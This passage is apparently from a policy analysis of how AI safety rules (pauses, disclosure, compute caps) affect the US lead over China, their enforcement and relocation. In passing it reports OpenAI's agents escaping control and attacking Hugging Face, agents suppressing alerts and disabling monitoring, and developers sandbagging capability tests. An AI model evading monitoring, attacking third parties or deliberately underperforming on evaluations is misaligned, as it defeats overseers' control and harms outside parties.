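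Blocking the copying has proved difficult. Operators spread requests over many paid accounts and send them through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", which hide where the requests come from. When a company blocks one route, they switch automatically to another. ASIS International reports that a House committee found Chinese firms kept their access through proxies and resellers even after American laboratories tightened their controls. A limit on what American companies build would therefore withhold from copiers capabilities that the companies' security teams have so far failed to protect.

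This evidence shows that copying is common, but not how much slower Chinese developers would be without it. The number of tokens taken is a poor measure, because a developer might have produced similar training data itself at a higher price. Anthropic and OpenAI also have reasons to stress the threat, because they compete with the companies they accuse and because distillation helps to explain why Chinese models are so close to American ones despite export controls. But even Anthropic credits Chinese laboratories with world-class talent and real innovations.

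### When rivals keep their speed

A short pause may slow rivals very little. When the pause begins, a rival six months behind still has six months' worth of American models to copy. It slows down only as it approaches the best of them, so a year-long halt would slow it mostly in the later months. If the leader paused for only three months, its lead could shrink by nearly three months.

The effect also depends on what a rule keeps off the market. Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, so delaying public release directly hinders it. If a licensing authority held a model back for three months while its developer continued research, rivals would have to wait to copy the model, and the leader would lose little and could even extend its lead. A waiting period has no such effect, because the developer can sell the new model at once and competitors can start copying it the same day. If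 a pause required companies to devote all their compute to customers, access to existing models might become cheaper, which would help anyone distilling them.

Only a country in the lead can slow its rivals by depriving them of models to copy. If Britain capped its own developers, Chinese companies could go on copying American models. If only one American company stopped, they could copy another's. An American limit would also do less to slow China's leading developers if they relied mainly on their own research, and the rate of leakage would move closer to zero as they became more self-sufficient. A rival government could also respond to a pause by spending more to try to overtake the leader while the pause lasted.

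Unlike distillation, theft can reach models that a company has never released. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against a foreign state. If a country races ahead, its rival may steal the same model soon afterwards, so slowing down while improving security might give the country a larger lead when it matters most.

To see roughly when the trade is worth making, suppose a country is eight months ahead and a rival has a 50% chance of stealing its best model, which would remove the whole lead.

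expected lead without a pause = 8 × 50% = 4 months

expected lead after a three-month pause = 5 × (1 − chance of theft)

The pause leaves the country's position unchanged if it cuts the chance of theft to 20%, and any larger cut improves it. But security improvements count as a benefit of the pause only if the company couldn't have made them while training new models.

### The case against slowing down

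American officials reject a slowdown because they expect China to continue. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He thinks the US defence budget would be irrelevant if America lost the AI race. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. President Trump has also said, "Whoever wins AI, wins."

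A serious argument supports these slogans. Even a short lead can give a country much more power if its model crosses an important threshold first. Anthropic gives the example of Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. Anthropic gave selected partners access in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had reached that level first, its government could have used the same ability to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws.

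Uncertainty about the size of the lead is another reason not to use it up. A three-month pause would use up a quarter of a 12-month lead but three-quarters of a four-month one, and both lengths fall within the published estimates. If AI is beginning to speed up AI research, whoever passes a certain point first may pull away, and a leader that had paused just before that point could not make up the lost time. Once a public that fears AI had got used to a pause, officials might also find it hard to end the pause on schedule.

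The AI Futures Project replies that a pause can be temporary. The United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead, and in the meantime China might slow down too, because it also has reasons to fear an accident. This would work only if the American government knew how advanced China's unreleased models were and noticed a change early enough for American companies to restart. The project bases its confidence on the American lead, which it cannot measure to within four months.

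thezvi is less worried, since he thinks that the United States has other ways to hold China back. Amodei has the same idea. In his November essay, he wants domestic limits to go together with controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic estimates that tighter chip controls and an end to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

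Amodei wrote in September that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time well, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He estimates that the American lead is at most about a year. The United States therefore cannot get all of that extra time by acting alone unless the limits also slow China considerably or export controls widen the gap. Otherwise, China has to agree to slow down too, which is the third step in his plan.

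David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, objects instead that companies that fear their own models can slow down without a law. "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," he wrote, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He also suspects Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. Sacks is right that no law prevents a company from delaying its own model. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful one, which is why Amodei says that voluntary action by a single company is not enough.

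### Is it a race?

Some people think that comparing leads wrongly treats AI competition as a race with a finish line, after which the loser can do nothing. Anthropic, which strongly wants the United States to stay ahead, warns that the word "race" can mislead for this reason. It expects a continuing contest over AI models, their adoption at home, their sale abroad and political stability. If that is right, a country can recover from a delay of a few weeks.

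China may also have a different goal. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes its strategy as "fast follow", in which it accepts models that are a year or two behind and uses them more widely than America does in factories, robots and weapons. On this view, American safety rules for frontier developers affect the part of the competition where the United States is strongest and China is not trying to win.

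The value of a lead also depends on how likely people are to lose control of an AI system. If they do, it does not help an American much that an American company built it. If the chance of a takeover at full speed were 75%, the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure, winning would be nearly worthless. Someone who puts that chance at 1% and fears Chinese military power will want to keep almost every month of lead. Much of the disagreement about pauses comes from different estimates of this chance, so better estimates of the lead would not settle it.

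Pursuing a lead can make a rival less willing to stop. According to NDTV Profit, Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that China would never allow any country to dominate AI. His remark supports Bessent's prediction that China will not pause, and suggests that American talk of winning is one reason.

The US and Chinese governments do talk about AI, which Bessent said in May was possible because "we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, *US can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). In November he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release and to set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). These topics resemble testing and incident-reporting duties, and he did not mention a limit on the speed of development. China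 therefore seems likelier to match the rules that use up the least lead than those that use up the most.

### Chip exports matter more than light rules

Alexander's main reply to the race objection is that its supporters worry about the wrong policy. In his post on Astral Codex Ten, he calculates that rules costing 2% would reduce a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. He compares this with IFP's projections of the compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would reduce that to ten times, and direct sales of advanced American chips to China would reduce it to about two.

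The same formula shows how different these effects are. A fall from ten times to two is a fivefold loss of relative compute.

time lost through chip sales = ln(5) ÷ ln(15) = 0.59 years ≈ 7 months

time lost through safety rules = ln(10 ÷ 9.8) ÷ ln(15) = 0.0075 years ≈ 3 days

On these figures, chip sales would use up about 80 times as much of the U.S. lead as the safety rules would. This ratio does not depend on G, because faster or slower growth changes both delays in the same proportion. It does depend on IFP's projections, which describe the chips added in one year. China's total stock of chips would take longer to catch up, so the U.S. lead would shrink gradually.

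The US government has not settled the question since Alexander wrote. In May 2026, reporters asked Bessent whether the government had cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to several large Chinese companies, and he said there had been "a lot of back and forth", Avcioglu reports. Bessent has also told Congress that keeping advanced chips from other countries is "very important", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

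Some supporters of chip sales argue that controls push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic answers that Chinese industrial plans predate the controls, and cites an analysis that expects Huawei to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Others say that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient. Alexander replies that the same people never recommend strict safety rules as a way to make American engineers more efficient.

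Alexander's comparison works well for disclosure and testing, but he goes too far when he calls chip sales "orders of magnitude worse than any safety regulation". A one-year freeze on training compute would also leave a developer behind by a factor of five in compute, which is about seven months of lead, the same as the chip sales. A one-year pause would use up more of the lead than the chip sales would. Alexander had in mind the American bills of 2025, none of which was nearly as strict as a pause, and he accepts that much stricter rules could one day make Chinese competition a relevant objection.

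He also doubts that light safety rules reduce the lead at all. Verifying where chips are, for example, would make smuggling harder. And a small rule that prevents an accident could spare the country a much harsher one later. These benefits are speculative, but they only have to make up for three days of lost lead.

### The delays of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training for two weeks and added security controls after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models (Kahn 2026, Fortune). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. According to Mathur, Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work and has built restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models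 from theft.

Two weeks without any progress would set a developer back as much as a 10% rise in training costs would. Six weeks would use up between 12% and 23% of a lead of six to 12 months. Both figures are upper limits, since neither company stopped all of its research. Anthropic can keep improving its methods until January, which may let it train the postponed model more efficiently.

Anthropic finished its three internal models during the months of OpenAI's pause. It had almost certainly planned them beforehand, so they are not leakage, but OpenAI still lost ground to its closest rival. The American agencies' advisory offers little evidence of how Chinese developers reacted, because it mostly describes copying that took place before August.

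When Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call in public, while Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI then matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, though thezvi complains that neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee would have. A promise of access is much easier for a competitor to copy than a delay, because it hardly slows the competitor's progress.

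It is too early to look for rivals' responses to Anthropic's postponement. A rival that decided in December to speed up would need months to train a model, and outsiders could not easily tell that model from one already planned. Diario TI reports that Amodei calls his company's measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, which gives competitors less reason to change their plans.

A delay by one company can also reduce its country's lead less than a national rule of the same length. Suppose the best American developer is eight months ahead of China and the second-best is six. If the first stops for three months, its own lead falls to five months, but the country's lead falls only to six, because the second company is then ahead. If a law stops both, the country's lead falls to five. But a law would also stop Chinese developers from turning to the second company's new models for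 data, so it might slow them in a way that one company's pause cannot.

Companies that slow down voluntarily also choose when to do it. OpenAI slowed down after a serious failure, when continuing might have been more expensive than stopping. Anthropic did so before training had begun, so it did not have to abandon an expensive run halfway through. A legal pause would apply to every developer it covered at once, whatever stage their work had reached, and foreign competitors could read its length in the statute and plan around it.

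## Can each kind of rule be enforced?

A developer that is tempted to break a rule will weigh what it would gain against the penalty and the chance that the regulator finds out. If it thinks only about money, the smallest fine that will deter it is:

fine needed = gain from the breach ÷ chance of detection

Ignoring a disclosure law might save a large developer $1 million a year in paperwork. Ignoring a 90-day pause would let a developer that spends $25 billion a year on training continue about $6.2 billion of work. If the regulator detects half of all breaches, it needs a fine of $2 million to deter the disclosure breach and $12.4 billion to deter the pause breach. Bad publicity also deters companies, but it would have to be a much stronger deterrent to stop them from ignoring a pause.

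| Rule | What a regulator must observe | Who holds the information | What a breach gains the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Whether a document exists and whether it is true | Anyone can see that a public document is missing, but often only the developer knows that one is false | Less paperwork, or a weakness that stays hidden |
| Incident reporting | Whether an incident happened | The developer, and sometimes the victim | No bad publicity or investigation |
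| Testing duty | Whether the tests were thorough and covered the version on sale | The developer and its testers | An earlier launch |
| Licensing | Whether anyone trains or sells an unapproved model | Customers know about sales, but few outsiders know about training | All the sales of a model that might have failed |
| Compute cap | How much compute went into a training run | The developer and the owner of the data centre | A stronger model than law-abiding rivals have |
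| Waiting period | Which models researchers use in their work | The developer | Faster research |
| Pause | Whether any work is improving the models | The developer | Months of progress while rivals stand still |

Some of the most profitable breaches are easier to detect because of their size. A training run far above a cap occupies a large data centre for months, and many employees know about it. By contrast, a researcher can break a waiting period by asking the new model for help with an experiment, and this leaves a trace only in the company's own logs.

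### Missing reports and false ones

Anyone can check a company's website for a safety framework. Confidential reports are almost as easy to monitor, as long as the regulator knows which companies must file them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that New York's law makes large developers register and renew every two years, while California has no register.

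False or incomplete reports are much harder to detect. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's published framework requires special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. The group said that the model had reached that level but that OpenAI did not appear to have added the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified in the model's safety report when the safeguards apply.

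The dispute shows a weakness in laws that enforce a company's own promises. OpenAI wrote the promise and could then explain what it meant. SB 53 also excuses false statements that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. The dispute does not appear to have led to a fine under the law.

Developers can also challenge a disclosure duty in court. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a separate California law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 is less open to this objection because it lets developers redact trade secrets.

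### How large are the penalties?

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For a developer at the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, or about 18 hours of sales. For OpenAI, with annual revenue of about $40 billion, it is 0.0025%, or about 13 minutes of sales.

The EU can impose much larger fines. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with revenue of $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion. That is enough to deter almost any false report, even if the Commission catches only one in ten, but it is only about a tenth of the $12.4 billion needed to deter a breach of the 90-day pause. To enforce a pause, a government would therefore need the power to stop the work directly, for example by shutting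 down a data centre. The Commission has been able to fine these providers only since August 2026, so it has had little time to do so.

California's law also relies on employees, who can sue a developer that retaliates against them for raising concerns, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Once an employee shows that retaliation probably contributed to the company's action, the company must prove it had other, legitimate reasons. The strongest protections cover only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer outside the safety team may have less protection.

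### California's case against OpenAI

The largest enforcement action so far began on 16 November 2026, when California sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack began. Such delays are a problem for any incident-reporting duty. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, but Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that the law does not define "discover". A developer that monitors its models badly may therefore report late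 without breaking the law. SB 53 also may not have required a report of this attack at all. The attack injured nobody, so the duty might apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

Investigators have struggled to get information even after a public incident. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI in August (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and California followed with a subpoena in September. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory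 has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The company told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, reports IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both of the named defendants, the total would be small:

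80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements, and reach a much higher total. But the state's other demands matter more. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a judge to order changes in how the company tests its models. Such an order could delay OpenAI's development more than anything in SB 53.

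### Models that stay inside the company

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. Kwon and Casper find gaps in how California's and New York's laws, the EU's rules and the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act treat models that only their developer uses. Such models often have fewer safeguards than public ones. Developers also give them access to private code and let them start training runs.

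California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party. A developer that trains several models for its own research, as Anthropic did in 2026, therefore does not have to publish a transparency report on them until it offers them to somebody else. Both laws require large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines how much use is extensive. The regulator gets a confidential summary of the risks every quarter, but it gets neither the test data nor an independent way to check the summary.

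A quarterly summary can also miss changes. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that its developer assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the developer considers each change minor, it doesn't have to disclose anything until the next summary.

The EU's gap is slightly different. Its Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers a model's whole life. But developers have to submit the detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results only when they put the model on the market. For a model used only internally, the regulator mainly receives a high-level description of the company's procedures, in which the company sets its own level of acceptable risk.

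The federal bill's main sanction is a ban on release, which would not deter a company that never planned to release its model. Officials could demand the code, data and weights of an internal model, but they would first have to know the model existed. Kwon and Casper conclude that whistleblowers may be the only reliable source of information about breaches involving internal models. They contrast this with American nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

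These gaps weaken disclosure duties, but they would make a pause or a waiting period almost entirely ineffective. Both rules restrict work that happens before release, which a law that applied only to released models would not cover.

### Why laws count compute, and what the count misses

Legislators would prefer to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments therefore use training compute as a substitute. Developers can estimate compute before a training run begins, and for years more compute reliably produced better models. GPT-4, for example, used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2.

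Compute is also easier to monitor than ideas. Frontier training needs huge amounts of electricity and scarce chips, and only one to three companies perform many of the steps in making those chips. Belfield proposes that developers notify the government before a large run, that data centres report how their chips are used, and that auditors check the reports. An auditor could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn only whether a chip is in use, which protects trade secrets but means the check cannot distinguish training from serving customers.

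Belfield assumed that more training compute would continue to drive progress. In September 2024, the month he wrote, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Part of the capability of such models comes from compute at run time, which a limit on training compute does not cover. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, even if each is far below the threshold.

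Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, causes a related problem because it can add a lot of capability for relatively little compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that training after the initial phase once took about 1% of a model's training compute, and that observers in 2025 put the share at 10% to 20%. SB 53 counts this compute, but a FLOP spent on reinforcement learning may improve a model much more than one spent earlier. Better algorithms weaken the threshold further, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability.

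Training compute is also difficult to count. A law has to say whether to include the compute that generated artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer restarted. Another difficult case is when a model above the threshold discovers a better design, and the developer uses that design to train a powerful model below the threshold. If states answer these questions differently, the same model could be subject to the law in one state and exempt in another. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, also doubts that the EU's phrase "cumulative compute" used for training can cover reasoning models unless regulators stretch it quite far. He expects more companies to reach the frontier if initial training stops being the main source of progress, which would make it harder for regulators to watch them all.

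The same flaws do far more harm to a cap than to a disclosure threshold. If a disclosure law sets its threshold badly, a few developers write unnecessary reports and a few others escape reporting, but hardly anyone would redesign a model to avoid a report. Under a cap, every frontier developer would have a reason to shift work to whatever the law failed to count, and capabilities would keep growing.

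### Thresholds based on scores or companies

A law could instead limit a model's score on capability tests. Developers normally want high scores, but under such a law they would want low ones, which are easy to get on purpose. A developer could give the model less time to think, withhold its tools or train it to fail certain questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a law applies only once a company has found a dangerous capability, the company has an incentive not to look for one. Independent testers would reduce both problems. Advertising would too, because a company would struggle to market a model as highly capable while reporting low scores to the regulator, but this doesn't apply to models the company never releases.

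Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. In their example, a law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The regulator would not have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, because the company would report regularly on everything it trains, stores or uses. The law could also cover risks that do not depend on any one model, such as the theft of algorithms or sabotage by an employee. SB 53 already does this in part by combining its compute threshold with a company revenue test.

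A developer might split its spending among several companies to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat linked companies as one in banking and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier developers. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend much less. Distillation makes this more likely because it lets a developer catch up cheaply. They admit they have no very good answer for those companies.

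A company threshold works well for disclosure because it identifies who must report. For a cap or a pause, it identifies which companies to watch, but the regulator still has to find out what they are doing.

### Auditors inside the company

An auditor with an employee's access could see which models researchers use during a waiting period, which no outside check on chips would reveal. Auditors could also compare a data centre's records with the company's list of experiments, read the code and question staff. Both the AI Futures Project and Amodei want auditors to have this access, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit some voluntarily.

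Rules about how a company divides its compute would demand very accurate auditing. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares, for example, leave 5% of compute for capability research and reserve 25% for published safety research. A company that passed off a fifth of its safety research as something it was not could double its compute for capabilities:

5% + (25% ÷ 5) = 10%

An auditor would therefore have to notice that the company was using 5% of its compute for a different purpose from the one in its records. Many cases would be open to dispute, although the duty to publish the results would help outsiders judge whether the research justified the compute.

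Auditors also depend on records that may be incomplete even if the company is honest. According to the Associated Press, the complaint against OpenAI says the company reported in October that AI agents working inside it could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An audit would need logs that neither employees nor AI agents could alter.

The auditors could become too friendly with the company, especially if it paid them or could dismiss them. They would also see secrets worth billions of dollars to a competitor. A government could pay and vet them as it does nuclear inspectors, but it would have to find people who understand frontier research and would work for much less than the companies would pay.

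### Foreign services and free downloads

A government has considerable power over a foreign developer that sells access to a model it runs on its own servers. The developer needs payment companies, app stores and customers in the country, and the government can order them to stop dealing with it. The EU's AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, to appoint a representative in the EU. The European Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

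How well these powers work depends on the size of the market. Suppose a foreign developer earns $1 billion a year worldwide, including $20 million in the country that regulates it. A fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would be $30 million, more than the developer earns in that country. If it has no property there for the government to seize, it may prefer to leave without paying. The government can then block the service, but it will not get the report or test it wanted.

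Blocking does little if the developer has published the model's weights. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company claimed that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download its R1 model or use a copy that another company hosted.

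Governments can restrict hosted copies of an open model by barring domestic cloud companies and marketplaces such as OpenRouter from offering it, and by telling banks or public agencies not to use it. This would cover much of the legitimate use, because serving a large model to many customers takes a lot of chips. It would not stop a criminal who had downloaded a copy and rented servers abroad, and anyone could publish a modified version under another name. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider restricting who may possess powerful models, but warn that this would threaten personal liberty and doubt that it would work without intensive international cooperation. If dangerous models spread widely, they favor investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

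Free downloads undermine licensing most directly, because holding back a dangerous model no longer helps once a foreign developer publishes an equally capable one. Compute caps, waiting periods and pauses have the further problem that a government cannot send inspectors into foreign data centres without permission. Its best way to influence training abroad is through the supply of chips. Belfield suggests letting countries import advanced chips only if they regulate frontier AI to an agreed standard, but only the few countries that control the supply could impose that condition.

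Disclosure duties lose much less, because a report about OpenAI's models is just as informative if Z.ai publishes nothing. A government can also download an open model and test it without asking the developer, so it may learn more about what that model can do than California learns from a summary of a closed one. But it still cannot tell how the foreign developer trained the model or whether the developer has a stronger, unreleased one.

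## Do developers and their activity move abroad?

A developer that dislikes a country's rule could leave or threaten to leave. The threat alone may persuade the government to weaken the rule. AI companies have already made such threats, according to *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a blog post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The post argues that American companies would be bluffing, because the president could easily stop them from leaving.

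### Could a frontier company leave the United States?

Redwood imagines a company that wants to be completely independent of the US government. Such a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad. If it moved its headquarters but still rented computing power from Amazon or Microsoft, it would depend on firms that have to obey the US government.

The US government can block chip exports under the Export Administration Regulations, which it has already used to restrict sales to the Chinese company Huawei. Taking controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if they stay with the same owner. The president can change which items the rules cover without asking Congress.

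Another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, covers the money and the models. It lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign interest if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company that left its chips behind would still need to deal with someone in its new country, such as a bank or a landlord, so the law would probably apply to it too. Breaking either law is a crime punishable by prison.

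A frontier AI company would find it nearly impossible to move abroad in secret. It would need to move millions of chips, and smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand. At 5,000 chips a batch, each million would take 200 shipments. Hundreds or thousands of employees would also have to know about the plan.

The company's leaders could instead abandon everything and start again abroad with their own money. Redwood Research thinks this would lose them their competitive position unless they were already far ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States. The US government could press foreign chipmakers not to supply the new company by threatening their access to American equipment and software. Major international banks would refuse its business to protect their access to the American market, so it would struggle even to pay salaries.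 If the leaders illegally took the model weights with them, the appearance of a powerful model without a long training run would look suspicious.

The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 supports Redwood's view of how fast the executive branch can act. The order behind it restricted model access and did not test the government's power to stop a relocation, but it used the same export rules.

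The rest of Redwood's case is a prediction that the public, Congress and security officials would demand action if a frontier company left. The post compares such a departure to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative". One objection is that the same administration has been fairly relaxed about selling chips abroad. Redwood replies that chip sales bring profits and tax revenue to the United States and that the government can stop them later, whereas it would find it hard to make a company come back.

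This prediction seems right for a sudden departure. But the powers are discretionary, and a president who opposed a limit that Congress had passed might use them half-heartedly. The powers also don't cover moves between states. If California capped the size of training runs inside the state, developers could train in Texas instead. California's disclosure law avoids this problem because it covers any developer whose models are accessible in the state, wherever the developer is based.

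### Slower ways of moving

A developer can escape some rules while remaining under the government's jurisdiction. If an American compute cap applied only to data centres in the United States, a company could keep its headquarters, staff and bank accounts in San Francisco and train its largest models elsewhere. It would not have to move any chips. If its total compute doubled every year and it installed every new chip abroad, at least half of its compute would be abroad after one year.

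share abroad after one year = 1 ÷ 2 = 50%

share abroad after two years = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%

A Biden administration rule, since rescinded, would have stopped this after the first year by requiring companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. Officials could still refuse to let advanced chips go to the new sites, and Redwood expects a substantial backlash against even a gradual move. But the post also reports finding no good estimates of where each frontier company's compute is located, so outsiders could easily miss a slow shift until it was well advanced.

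Legislators can prevent much of this by applying a cap to everything an American company trains, in any country, because the company would then have no reason to build abroad. The United States could enforce such a cap because American courts could still reach the company's executives, bank accounts and most of its customer contracts.

Developers can move training abroad faster by renting compute than by building data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that the largest compute providers already have data centres in many countries and that customers use them remotely, so customers could shift their computing between countries fairly easily. It also warns that if one country acts alone, malicious users and high-risk projects will move to places with less scrutiny. The amount of compute that moves would then be a misleading measure of leakage. If 5% of a country's training compute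 moved abroad but included the most reckless projects, the share of risk that moved could be much larger.

Researchers are harder to keep in a country than chips. The measures Redwood describes probably would not stop individual researchers from emigrating with their savings and joining a foreign laboratory. Redwood doubts that their knowledge would be enough to compete with American developers. That is plausible for a group starting from nothing, but a foreign laboratory that already has chips and engineers may need only a few good ideas, which one experienced researcher could supply.

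The argument also doesn't cover new companies. Founders who start abroad have no chips, weights or corporate funds to take out of the United States, so an export rule has nothing to block. They would still have to buy chips from manufacturers that Washington can influence and raise billions of dollars, possibly without American investors. A strict American rule is therefore unlikely to produce a foreign competitor at the frontier within months, but it could affect where people found companies over several years.

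It would be difficult to prove that a rule caused a move. A researcher may move to Paris because of a pause in AI development, a visa problem or a partner's job. Governments also compete for AI companies in several ways. *Governing Through the Cloud* predicts that some governments that doubt the risks of AI will offer light regulation to attract investment, much as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes. Lancieri adds that countries also use privacy and intellectual property law to promote their interests in this competition. If a developer opened a laboratory in a country with lenient safety rules and lenient copyright law, outsiders could not easily tell which had mattered more.

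### Countries that cannot stop a company

Most of the costs Redwood describes are specific to leaving the United States. Britain has its own export controls, but it cannot cut a departing company off from Nvidia's chips, banking in dollars or the largest cloud companies. A developer that moved from London to San Francisco would move closer to all three.

Some companies could shift work out of Britain without leaving it. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, which could assign a project to staff in California. If almost all of Google's AI data centres are in the United States, as Redwood reports, a British cap on domestic data centres might restrict little of DeepMind's training even if no work moved. A British rule about which models people in Britain may use would still apply to Google.

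American power also limits where an American company could move to escape US rules. Redwood expects the US government to block moves even to friendly countries, and cites earlier pressure on allies. The United States has made international banks disclose Americans' holdings, threatened allies that were slow to enforce chip controls against China, and used sanctions to make European companies stop trading with Iran. A small country that took in a frontier developer would risk similar treatment.

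The same compute cap would therefore cause less relocation from the United States than from Britain. But relocation is only one form of leakage, and an American cap could still help foreign developers that had never operated in the country.

### How responsive is AI activity to cost?

*Governing Through the Cloud* called in 2024 for analysis of the "elasticity of the global compute and AI markets" and of how far businesses will go to avoid oversight. Elasticity measures how strongly people respond to a change in cost:

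elasticity = percentage change in activity ÷ percentage change in its cost

If the elasticity of training in a country with respect to its cost were −2, a rule that raised the cost by 1% would reduce training there by 2%, and one that raised it by 10% would reduce training by about 20%. If the elasticity were −0.1, the reductions would be 0.1% and 1%. A disclosure duty that adds 1% to costs would cause little movement in either case.

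This number alone would not give the leakage rate, because some of the lost training might not happen anywhere. A government would also need to know how much of it reappeared abroad. An elasticity would be even less help with a pause, which forbids an activity instead of making it slightly more expensive. Economists have measured responses to both kinds of rule in finance, where they have records of hundreds of companies over many years.

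### A disclosure rule: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. It required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and companies to maintain internal controls over their finances. Foreign companies with shares on American exchanges also had to comply. Like an AI disclosure duty, the law mostly required information and procedures and left companies free to run their business.

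The heads of the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both said that the law was driving foreign companies away. Piotroski and Srinivasan (2008) tested this claim in *Regulation and Bonding*, using 1,503 listings that foreign companies from 82 countries made in New York or London between June 1995 and June 2006. These companies could choose freely between the two cities, so their choices should quickly show whether the new law had made New York less attractive.

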